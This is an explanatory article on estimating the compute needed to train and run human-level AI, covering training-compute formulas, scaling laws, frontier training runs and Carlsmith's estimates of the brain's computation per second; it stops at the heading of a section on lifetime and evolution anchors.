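# How much compute human-level AI needs, and how it is estimated

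## What is being estimated, and in what units

Researchers have tried for decades to estimate how much computation it would take to train or run human-level AI, meaning a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled human can do. Their starting points have been as different as the activity of neurons and the error rate of text predictors. They focus on computation, or "compute", partly because more of it has tended to produce more capable systems, and partly because it has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

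Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) contains several lines of reasoning, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, summarized in 2022. One leads to an estimate of about $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations and another to about $10^{41}$, roughly ten trillion times as many. The largest known training run took about $5 \times 10^{26}$.

### Training once, running many times

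"How much compute does human-level AI need?" can be a question about training compute or run-time compute, and people often confuse the two. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which apply a fixed pattern of arithmetic using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses data to adjust the parameters until the outputs are good. Training compute is the total used in this process, which happens once. Afterwards, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the finished parameters and run the system. Each copy then uses run-time compute (also called "inference compute") for every hour it works.

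An estimate of how fast the brain computes bears directly on how much compute a human-level AI needs to run. Using it to estimate training compute also requires an assumption about how much experience the system has to learn from.

The unit for both is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate, and relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts them as two, so published figures can differ by a factor of two. Some papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. These differences in convention matter little because the disputes in this field are over orders of magnitude (factors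 of ten).

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A language model reads text as tokens, which are mostly pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all its parameters are weights in matrix multiplications. For each token, each weight multiplies one number and the result is added to a sum. That is two operations per weight, so a model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ FLOP per token. This computation, called the "forward pass", is all the compute needed to run the model.

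Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the prediction error would change if each parameter changed. Every layer of the network needs two results here: the gradient with respect to its own weights, which determines how to adjust them, and the gradient with respect to its inputs, from which the layer before it computes its own. Each is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows, so the backward pass costs $4N$. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived in this way at $6N$ FLOP per training token. Over $D$ tokens the training compute is

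$$C \approx 6ND.$$

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has $1.75 \times 10^{11}$ parameters and was trained on $3 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, so its training compute was $6 \times 1.75 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 10^{11} \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. An Nvidia A100 chip has a peak rate of about $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, but large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. At 30 percent, one A100 would take about 110 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would take about 40 days.

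Running GPT-3 takes $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token. Boaz's 2022 essay *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* puts human speech at about 200 tokens a minute, and at that pace one copy of GPT-3 needs only about $10^{12}$ FLOP/s. Training a model takes $6ND$ FLOP and running it takes $2N$ FLOP per token, so the compute used to train it once could also run it on $3D$ tokens, three times the amount of its training data. For GPT-3 that is 900 billion tokens, or about 8,500 years of continuous speech.

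This comparison makes the machine look more efficient than it is, for two reasons. First, serving a real model is around a hundred times less efficient than the arithmetic suggests, by Boaz's numbers. Second, people think more than they say. Boaz allows $10^5$ to $10^6$ model evaluations for an hour of simulated human work, against roughly $10^4$ for an hour of speech, because a system may have to reason in steps and choose among many attempts. The compute needed to run one copy therefore depends on how much thinking the copy is assumed to do.

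How good is the $6ND$ rule itself? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations layer by layer for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the value from the rule. It does have limits:

- It leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of text the model takes in at once (its context). By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this work equals the rest when the context reaches twelve times the width of the network. For a network 8,192 numbers wide, that means about 98,000 tokens.
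- Some models, "mixtures of experts", use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. There $N$ has to be the active fraction, and the headline parameter count can mislead badly.
- If training goes over the same data several times, each pass counts.

### Loss, and how to divide a budget

The rule gives the cost of a training run but not what the run achieves. For that, researchers use the loss: the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from $N$ and $D$, and the most widely used general form is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 models:

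$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

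For GPT-3, the parameter penalty is 0.06 and the data penalty is 0.25, so GPT-3 was big enough and most of its avoidable error came from too little training data. The same was true of Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was also trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with a new model, Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times the data, using about the same compute. The formula gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. That difference is small, but on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

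The best division of a budget follows from the formula. With $6ND$ fixed, extra parameters cost tokens, and the loss is lowest where a small percentage change in one exactly offsets the opposite change in the other:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If the two exponents are equal, this reduces to $(D/N)^{\alpha} = B/A$, which does not depend on the budget, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this derivation and finds that the familiar ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to $B \approx 2.85A$ when both exponents are about 0.35.

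With 20 training tokens per parameter, the training rule becomes $C \approx 6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$. Several estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI depend on some version of this step. Because compute grows with the square of model size, a tenfold uncertainty in the required model size becomes a hundredfold uncertainty in training compute.

The ratio is also less settled than its wide use suggests. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, with data growing slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues later found exponents near 0.5 for both. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training takes smaller and smaller steps. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. If compute grows by seven orders of magnitude,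 exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 imply model sizes that differ by a factor of about 40. The three fitting methods in the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues also diverge for large models. For a model with a trillion parameters, one method prescribes 21 trillion tokens and another 94 trillion.

Near the optimum, at least, mistakes are cheap. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), which found 20 tokens per parameter close to optimal on a different dataset, gives a formula by which a tenfold departure from that ratio raises the loss by about 3 percent. (Cheap is relative. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, recovering 3 percent of loss takes nearly twice the budget.)

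Developers now deliberately depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimizes the training compute needed to reach a given loss, but a company with many users also spends $2N$ FLOP on every token it serves, so it prefers a smaller model trained for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the $6ND$ rule, that took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, slightly more than Chinchilla, for a model with a ninth of the parameters. The ratio of 20 is best read as a 2022 estimate of how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, and it gives roughly the least training compute at which a model of a given size is worth building.

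### A ruler of training runs

Requirements such as $10^{28}$ FLOP mean little without a comparison. The figures below for GPT-4 and later systems come from Epoch AI. The figure for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*, is a commonly used round number.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | about $10^{23}$ | round number |
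| GPT-3 (2020) | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | hardware and duration, from secondhand reports |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 (2025) | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | training time, hardware and company statements |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Epoch AI estimate |

Estimates of training compute vary in reliability. When a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, Epoch AI considers its estimate accurate to within a factor of 3. It classes its GPT-4 estimate as speculative, meaning the 90 percent interval extends a factor of 31 in either direction. For some closed models, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute is public, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for "reasoning" models,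 which spend extra compute at run time, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

This leaves a gap at the top of the scale, because most leading models are now of that kind and their developers keep the details private. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, lists no larger one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* entries from mid-September to 18 November 2026 include capability scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but no training compute for either. The closed frontier models of 2026 seem to have no public estimates of training compute.

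Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) listed Grok 4 as the largest model in September 2025, so one can guess that another year of that growth would put the largest run near $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. But the trend may not have held for single runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments with training recipes before they commit to long runs. It also notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Raw FLOP measures input, and better algorithms get more out of the same input, so some authors prefer to count "effective compute".

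Epoch's figures count the compute used to train the finished model but not the compute used in the experiments that led to it. Most estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI follow the same convention, so the total needed to develop it would be higher.

### What counts as human-level

Cotra's target was transformative AI, meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. Boaz distinguishes four things people mean by "artificial general intelligence". The first and weakest is a system that passes benchmarks such as IQ tests. The second is a system that can work as an above-average employee in many industries, which he narrows to remote-only jobs to exclude robotics. The third is deployment wide enough to replace or remake the work of a large share of people, and the fourth is conscious or superintelligent machines.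 Full automation of remote work, another common target, is stricter than his second meaning because it covers every remote job rather than many.

A looser definition of human-level AI lowers the compute estimate by requiring fewer tasks. Suppose every task has a threshold, the least training compute at which a system built with current methods does it as well as a skilled human. If a definition is a list of tasks, a single system meets it only when its training compute reaches the highest threshold on the list. Removing tasks can lower that maximum but never raise it. Limiting the definition to remote work removes the tasks that need robotics, and changing "nearly all" to "many" also removes the hardest desk jobs.

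The required reliability matters as much as the list of tasks, so two authors who agree on every task could still produce estimates an order of magnitude apart. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step job without an error in 36 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it does so in 82 percent. Boaz expects that cutting errors by a factor of $k$ multiplies the compute needed by $k$ to some power above 1. If so, going from 95 to 99 percent, a fivefold cut in errors, would by itself take more than five times the compute.

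Transformative AI has no clear place on this scale. Many copies of a system with large gaps in its abilities might transform the economy, in which case the training requirement would be lower than for human-level AI. But the definition depends on widespread use, so the cost of running the system also matters. Boaz doubts that a system costing 1,000 dollars an hour would replace human workers at scale, however well it did the job.

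The choice of definition has little effect on estimates that start from biology. In its summary, Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same biological anchors for somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. The reference point is a whole human brain under any of these definitions, and there is no obvious way to subtract the parts used for abilities a definition may not require, such as catching a ball.

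The main methods start from these quantities:

- Estimates of the brain's computation per second give a rate at which a human-level system might run, and most of the biological methods build on that rate.
- The lifetime anchor adds up the computation a human brain performs while it grows to adulthood.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons.
- The neural network anchors assume a model that matches the brain's processing rate and use scaling laws to work out how much training it needs.
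- The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing rate but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Loss-based estimates extrapolate the prediction error of language models to the point where their text would pass for human.
- Agent-based estimates begin with the cost of training systems to act in simulated worlds such as Minecraft.
- Multimodal estimates use scaling laws for models that learn from text, images and video together.
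- Task-based estimates begin with the work that existing systems already do, at a known cost in compute, and extrapolate to the rest.

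## How much computation the brain does each second

The human brain is the only system known to do everything a human can do, so it is a natural starting point for estimating how much compute human-level AI needs to run. People have estimated the brain's operations per second since at least the 1950s. Their estimates range from about $10^{11}$ to $10^{43}$, in units that do not always match. Most of the spread comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to copy.

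Carlsmith (2020) reviewed these figures in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He found no consensus and warned that the experts he talked to may have leaned towards low estimates. Cotra drew on his analysis for her biological anchors.

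He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the probability that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. He also called a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s plausible, and his median for one type of brain model was around $10^{15}$. These estimates are personal degrees of belief, and he asked readers to treat them as tentative.

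### Enough, but not the minimum

Carlsmith compares estimating the computation needed to match the brain with planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel gives a number that is enough, but it doesn't show how few a better design would need. There is also no single number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge, and he thinks the popular phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent of the brain" likewise doesn't pick out a single number.

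So the estimates give an amount of compute that would be enough. One adequate model of the brain can show this. None of the four methods below shows that a smaller amount would be too little, which would require ruling out every way of doing the same tasks with less compute, including ways that look nothing like a brain.

The budget also covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. This assumption matters a good deal on real chips.

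### Counting spikes

He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's working parts. A neuron receives electrical input from other neurons, and when its voltage crosses a threshold it fires a brief pulse, or spike, along a fibre. The fibre's branches meet other neurons at synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse releases chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The typical size of that change is the synapse's weight, which roughly corresponds to a parameter in an artificial network.

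A great deal more goes on inside each cell. The argument for ignoring most of it is that a process in a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the signals can leave out the rest. The core of the estimate is then one multiplication:

$$\underbrace{10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}}_{\text{synapses}} \times \underbrace{0.1\text{ to }1}_{\text{spikes per second}} \times \underbrace{1\text{ to }100}_{\text{FLOP per spike}} = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

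The synapse count comes from roughly $10^{11}$ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and the recordings may favour active cells. He bases his rate mainly on the brain's limited energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if every uncertain energy requirement is set low. At 1.8 per second, spiking would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

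The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike assumes that for each spike, the computer only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either happens or it doesn't. Eight bits of precision would probably be enough, since most measurements suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits.

The high figure of 100 FLOP includes the 40 that Rahul Sarpeshkar allotted to the receiving cell's response to a spike, a current that rises and decays over about 20 milliseconds. The other 60 leave room for complications.

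Neurons also have to decide when to fire. There are a thousand or more synapses for every neuron, so this might look like a rounding error. But a synapse costs something only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while a simulated neuron may need an update every millisecond, and the two differences roughly cancel. The cost then depends on how elaborate the model of the neuron is:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for $10^{11}$ neurons |
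|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial networks, 100 updates a second | $10^2$ | $10^{13}$ |
| Izhikevich model, two equations, 1,000 updates a second | $1.3 \times 10^4$ | about $10^{15}$ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks flows of ions, 10,000 updates a second | $1.2 \times 10^6$ | about $10^{17}$ |
| Seven-layer deep network, 1,000 updates a second | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | about $2 \times 10^{21}$ |

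Carlsmith takes the Hodgkin-Huxley row as his high end and guesses that most computational neuroscientists with a view would call even that overkill. Simple models have predicted real spikes fairly well. In one review, they matched 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. But the experimenters had injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites, the neuron's input branches. Nobody knows how accurate a prediction has to be, because the function of most neurons is unknown.

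Learning is one of the largest uncertainties. A rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on its two sides takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, which trains artificial networks, multiplies the compute needed to run the network by two or three. From this, Carlsmith guesses that learning also fits within 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, though he admits that no one knows what rule the brain uses. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, argued that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses.

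He thinks other signals in the brain add little computation. Neuropeptides, for example, diffuse slowly and reach whole groups of cells, and a nerve ending may need some 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3 percent of the energy a neuron does. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a process that is slow or uses little energy could still take a lot of computation to model.

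### How much detail to simulate

Mechanistic estimates depend most on when they count a synapse's computation. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike passes through the synapse, whereas many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With a time step of one millisecond, $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses need $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ updates a second. Even at the minimum of one FLOP per update, the low end of this estimate is at the top of Carlsmith's range.

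This explains part of the gap between his figures and those of Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 estimated the cost of whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software. They gave a separate figure for each level of detail, and these are five of them as Carlsmith reports them:

| What the emulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ |
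| Individual spiking neurons | $10^{18}$ |
| The cell's metabolism (the "metabolome") | $10^{25}$ |
| States of protein complexes | $10^{27}$ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | $10^{43}$ |

These figures are rough. The $10^{18}$ for spiking neurons looks too low by the method used for other rows, since $10^{15}$ elements, at 10 FLOP each per step and 1,000 steps a second, come to $10^{19}$. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most attendees expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, but they were not a random sample.

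Emulating a particular brain is also harder than matching human performance, because the software has to preserve whatever makes that brain behave as it does. A program that only has to write good code or review a scientific paper can use any method that works. The lower rows of the table therefore reflect the compute needed to simulate chemistry more than the compute needed for thinking.

One way to investigate which details of the brain matter is to test the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed structure in the data but not how the chip processes information. Researchers have far less access to brains, so it is hard to be confident that spikes and synapses are the right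 level of detail to count at all.

### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method estimates the brain's computation without relying on cell biology. Researchers pick a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, measure how much computation the machine uses, and scale that figure up to the whole brain.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computation from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with $10^9$ calculations per second, and multiplied that by $10^5$ to get $10^{14}$ calculations per second for the brain.

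Both steps are uncertain. Carlsmith estimates that the brain is from $10^3$ to $10^6$ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure could therefore give a whole-brain estimate anywhere from $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$.

The retina figure may be too low. Deep networks that predict how the retina's output cells respond to natural images need at least $10^7$ FLOP/s per cell, and the retina has about a million such cells. That makes $10^{13}$ FLOP/s for one retina, which scales up to $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP/s for a brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. The networks may be larger than necessary, since the researchers who built them wanted accurate predictions and had no particular reason to keep them small.

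One way to estimate the brain's compute is to compare the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes, with an artificial image classifier. The classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about $10^9$ FLOP per image. People can recognize around ten images a second, so the classifier would need about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s to match that pace. To extend this to the whole brain, Carlsmith also needs to estimate how much of the cortex does the same job as the classifier, and how much more compute the classifier would need to do that job as well as people do.

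He calls his values for both very made-up. In the middle case, 1 percent of the visual cortex does the classifier's job, and a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times the compute. The visual cortex holds between 1 and 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so the calculation is

$$\frac{10^{10} \times 100}{0.01 \times (0.01\text{ to }0.1)} = 10^{15}\text{ to }10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

His most generous and most cautious assumptions widen this to between $10^{13}$ and $3 \times 10^{17}$, almost the same range as the mechanistic method. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two numbers he invented could have moved the answer almost anywhere. The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, which a classifier doesn't do. He concludes only that a total well above $10^{17}$ would require the classifier to have a thousandth or less of the compute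 needed to do the work of about 1 percent of the primary visual cortex, itself a small part of the brain. He finds that a little hard to believe.

### Limits from energy and wiring

The limit method looks for a ceiling in physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information costs at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

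$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, and erasing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy. If each operation erased one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. The figure falls to about $10^{21}$ with eight-bit operations and about $10^{19}$ with the multiplier circuits of 2020.

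This would be a firm upper limit if the brain's work consisted of such operations, but it may not. In theory, a system can do arbitrarily long computations while erasing very few bits, and a physical process that takes the brain little energy might take a lot of computation to imitate digitally. Several experts nonetheless told Carlsmith that the number of bits the brain erases must be far larger than the number of FLOP needed to match it. He was mostly persuaded, partly because the other methods give lower estimates. The principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but converting that limit into required FLOP/s depends on expert judgment.

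The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how much communication its connections can support. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that signals in the brain can cross $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ to $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ connections each second, a measure called traversed edges per second. In a small sample of computers, each $10^{12}$ FLOP/s came with about $1.7 \times 10^9$ traversed edges per second. If brains had the same ratio, their capacity would be equivalent to $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions this estimate mainly to encourage further work and did not check it. Its weak point is the assumption that brains and computers have the same ratio. There is no strong reason to expect this, since the resources needed to move and combine signals are very different in cells and chips.

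### Why the true requirement could be lower

Carlsmith finds the arguments for a figure below his range stronger than the arguments for one above it. One argument for a lower figure applies his method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about $2 \times 10^{10}$ transistors that switch up to $10^9$ times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per switch and estimate $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. The chip delivers about $10^{14}$, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neurons differ from transistors, so the example doesn't show how far off the brain estimate is, but it does show that counting parts can greatly overstate how much computation a machine can do.

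The brain also shows signs of redundancy. Neurons are noisy, and large groups of them often seem to represent a single quantity. One study suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can be described by only about ten variables. A digital computer has little noise to average away, and could perhaps store those ten variables directly.

This suggests that part of the range is an upper bound. If the brain has $10^{14}$ synapses, each receives one spike a second, and each spike takes one FLOP, the total is $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. A programmer who understood the algorithm could simplify it. For example, if a hundred neighbouring neurons work together as one unit, the program only needs to represent the unit. On this view, $10^{14}$ FLOP/s is a conservative upper bound for an efficient human-level program.

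The same reasoning applies to memory. A 30-year-old has lived for about $10^9$ seconds. If each of their $10^{14}$ synapses held one independent bit of learned information, they would have had to retain an average of 100,000 new bits every second, including during sleep. The senses could deliver that much, but it is hard to say what this knowledge would be.

A more likely explanation is that the brain stores many of the same things in many places. Each small patch of visual cortex has to learn to detect edges for itself, because the brain can't copy synaptic weights from one patch to another. An artificial vision network can apply a single edge detector across the whole image. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters hold a fair amount of what people know, and at two bytes each they take up 350 gigabytes. At one byte per synapse, $10^{14}$ synapses would take up 100 terabytes, almost 300 times as much.

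The memory argument is good evidence that synapses outnumber learned facts, but weaker evidence about FLOP/s. The comparison with GPT-3 comes close to assuming the answer, because the question is how much a system needs to know to match a human, and GPT-3 does not match one. Spare capacity may also help the brain learn from fewer examples. Larger networks tend to learn more from each example, and children learn to talk from far less language than GPT-3 was trained on. Storing fewer bits also does not necessarily mean performing fewer operations. Programmers often store data in a bulkier form so that a program can look things up faster, and compressing it would slow the program down.

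### Why it could be higher

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the brain's computation at $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's median. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI in drug discovery, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. They were estimating when AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so the price of running a system mattered as much to their forecast as whether one could exist.

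These estimates imply very different hardware costs. A V100 chip cost about 10,000 dollars in 2020 and performs up to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Reaching $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would take ten chips, or roughly 4 dollars an hour if their price is spread over three years of continuous use. Reaching $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP/s would take one to ten million chips, or 400,000 to 4 million dollars an hour. These figures exclude electricity. Boaz doubted that a system costing 1,000 dollars an hour would replace many workers, and that price corresponds to about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Newer chips lower all these costs but don't change the ratios between them.

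Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are much less certain than the single figure suggests. They allow that AI might need far less computation than the brain, because engineers face fewer constraints than evolution did, or far more, because early versions of a technology are inefficient. They give an 80 percent probability that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's figure, or from about $10^{16}$ to $10^{25}$. The low end of that interval falls within Carlsmith's range, but the two estimates imply very different odds that a human-level system would be cheap to run.

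The best-known experimental support for numbers this high comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, the source of the last row in the table of neuron models. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell receiving random synaptic input. Only a large network, with seven layers of 128 channels each, succeeded. It needs about ten million multiplications, each with an addition, for every simulated millisecond. This is about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s for one neuron, or $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s for a brain of $10^{11}$ such neurons.

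The researchers also traced the difficulty to currents that depend on one type of receptor, called NMDA. When they removed those currents, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. So, at least in the simulation, dendrites use NMDA receptors in a way that simple models don't capture.

It is unclear whether this extra behaviour is useful to the brain, and Carlsmith gives several reasons for caution. The researchers thought a smaller network might do, and they required theirs to match exact spike times and voltages, which the brain may not depend on. He also points out that a system that takes a powerful computer to predict, such as a hurricane, is not necessarily a powerful computer itself. The researchers proposed a direct test: teaching a single living neuron a task that the seven-layer network can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong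 evidence for the higher figures.

There is also an argument that dendrites cannot add much computation. If a neuron sums 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function, at 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If it also has ten dendritic branches, each of which sums 100 of those inputs and applies its own function before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Since dendrites form a tree, there can be no more branch points than inputs, which caps the increase at about elevenfold.

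However, the cap holds only for a model that updates all its inputs at every step. If an estimate counts only the computation triggered by spikes, a neuron with 1,000 synapses needs about 1 FLOP per millisecond. Adding a hundred branches that must each be computed every millisecond would multiply that figure by hundreds.

Learning could raise the figure in a similar way. If each synapse updated ten interacting chemical variables a hundred times a second, it would need at least 1,000 FLOP/s, or $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Learning can be slow, so this estimate is less open to the usual objection that chemistry is too slow to affect what someone is thinking at a given moment.

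### From FLOP/s to actual chips

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a peak rate of about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, which is close to the brain's rate if $10^{14}$ FLOP/s is enough to match it. But the card could not run a model with $10^{14}$ synapses at close to its peak rate.

Graphics chips reach their peak speed when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. Spikes are sparse, so only about one synapse in a thousand is active in any given millisecond. A program can update every synapse at fixed intervals, but then it mostly multiplies by zero and loses most of the benefit that the brain gets from sparse activity. With an update every 10 milliseconds, $10^{14}$ synapses require $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. If only one in ten possible connections between nearby neurons exists, and the chip stores the missing ones as zeros, the requirement rises to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

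Alternatively, the program can process only the spikes that occur, but then it has to fetch a different weight from memory for almost every operation. At one byte per weight, $10^{14}$ spikes a second need $10^{14}$ bytes a second, and the card can read only about $10^{12}$. Reading the weights fast enough would therefore take 100 cards, and storing them would take more than 4,000, because the weights fill 100 terabytes and each card has 24 gigabytes. Eugene Izhikevich had no room for the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in a large brain simulation, so, as Carlsmith recounts, his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

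Running many copies at once helps with some of this, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for every copy, as companies do when they serve language models to many users. But different neurons fire in different copies, so the program soon multiplies by zero again. Chips that keep memory and arithmetic side by side would suit a spiking network better.

These overheads apply to software that imitates the brain synapse by synapse, which a human-level system need not do. Language models use dense arithmetic and comparatively few weights because that suits the hardware. GPT-3 generating text at the pace of human speech takes about $10^{12}$ FLOP/s, less than the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The sparsity objection is therefore strong against plans to run a copied brain on a gaming card, but weaker against the claim that some program that fits on the card could do the same work.

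The brain's FLOP/s is little evidence of whether engineers can find such a program. Carlsmith noted that by 2020 there was already a billion-dollar supercomputer, Japan's Fugaku, that performed $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, more than the top of his range. The nematode *C. elegans* is a smaller example. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at the Hodgkin-Huxley rate, simulating all of them takes less than $4 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s, which any phone can perform. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Machine learning gets around this problem by searching for the software instead of having people write it, and training compute is the computation that search takes.

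## Counting the computation of a lifetime and of evolution

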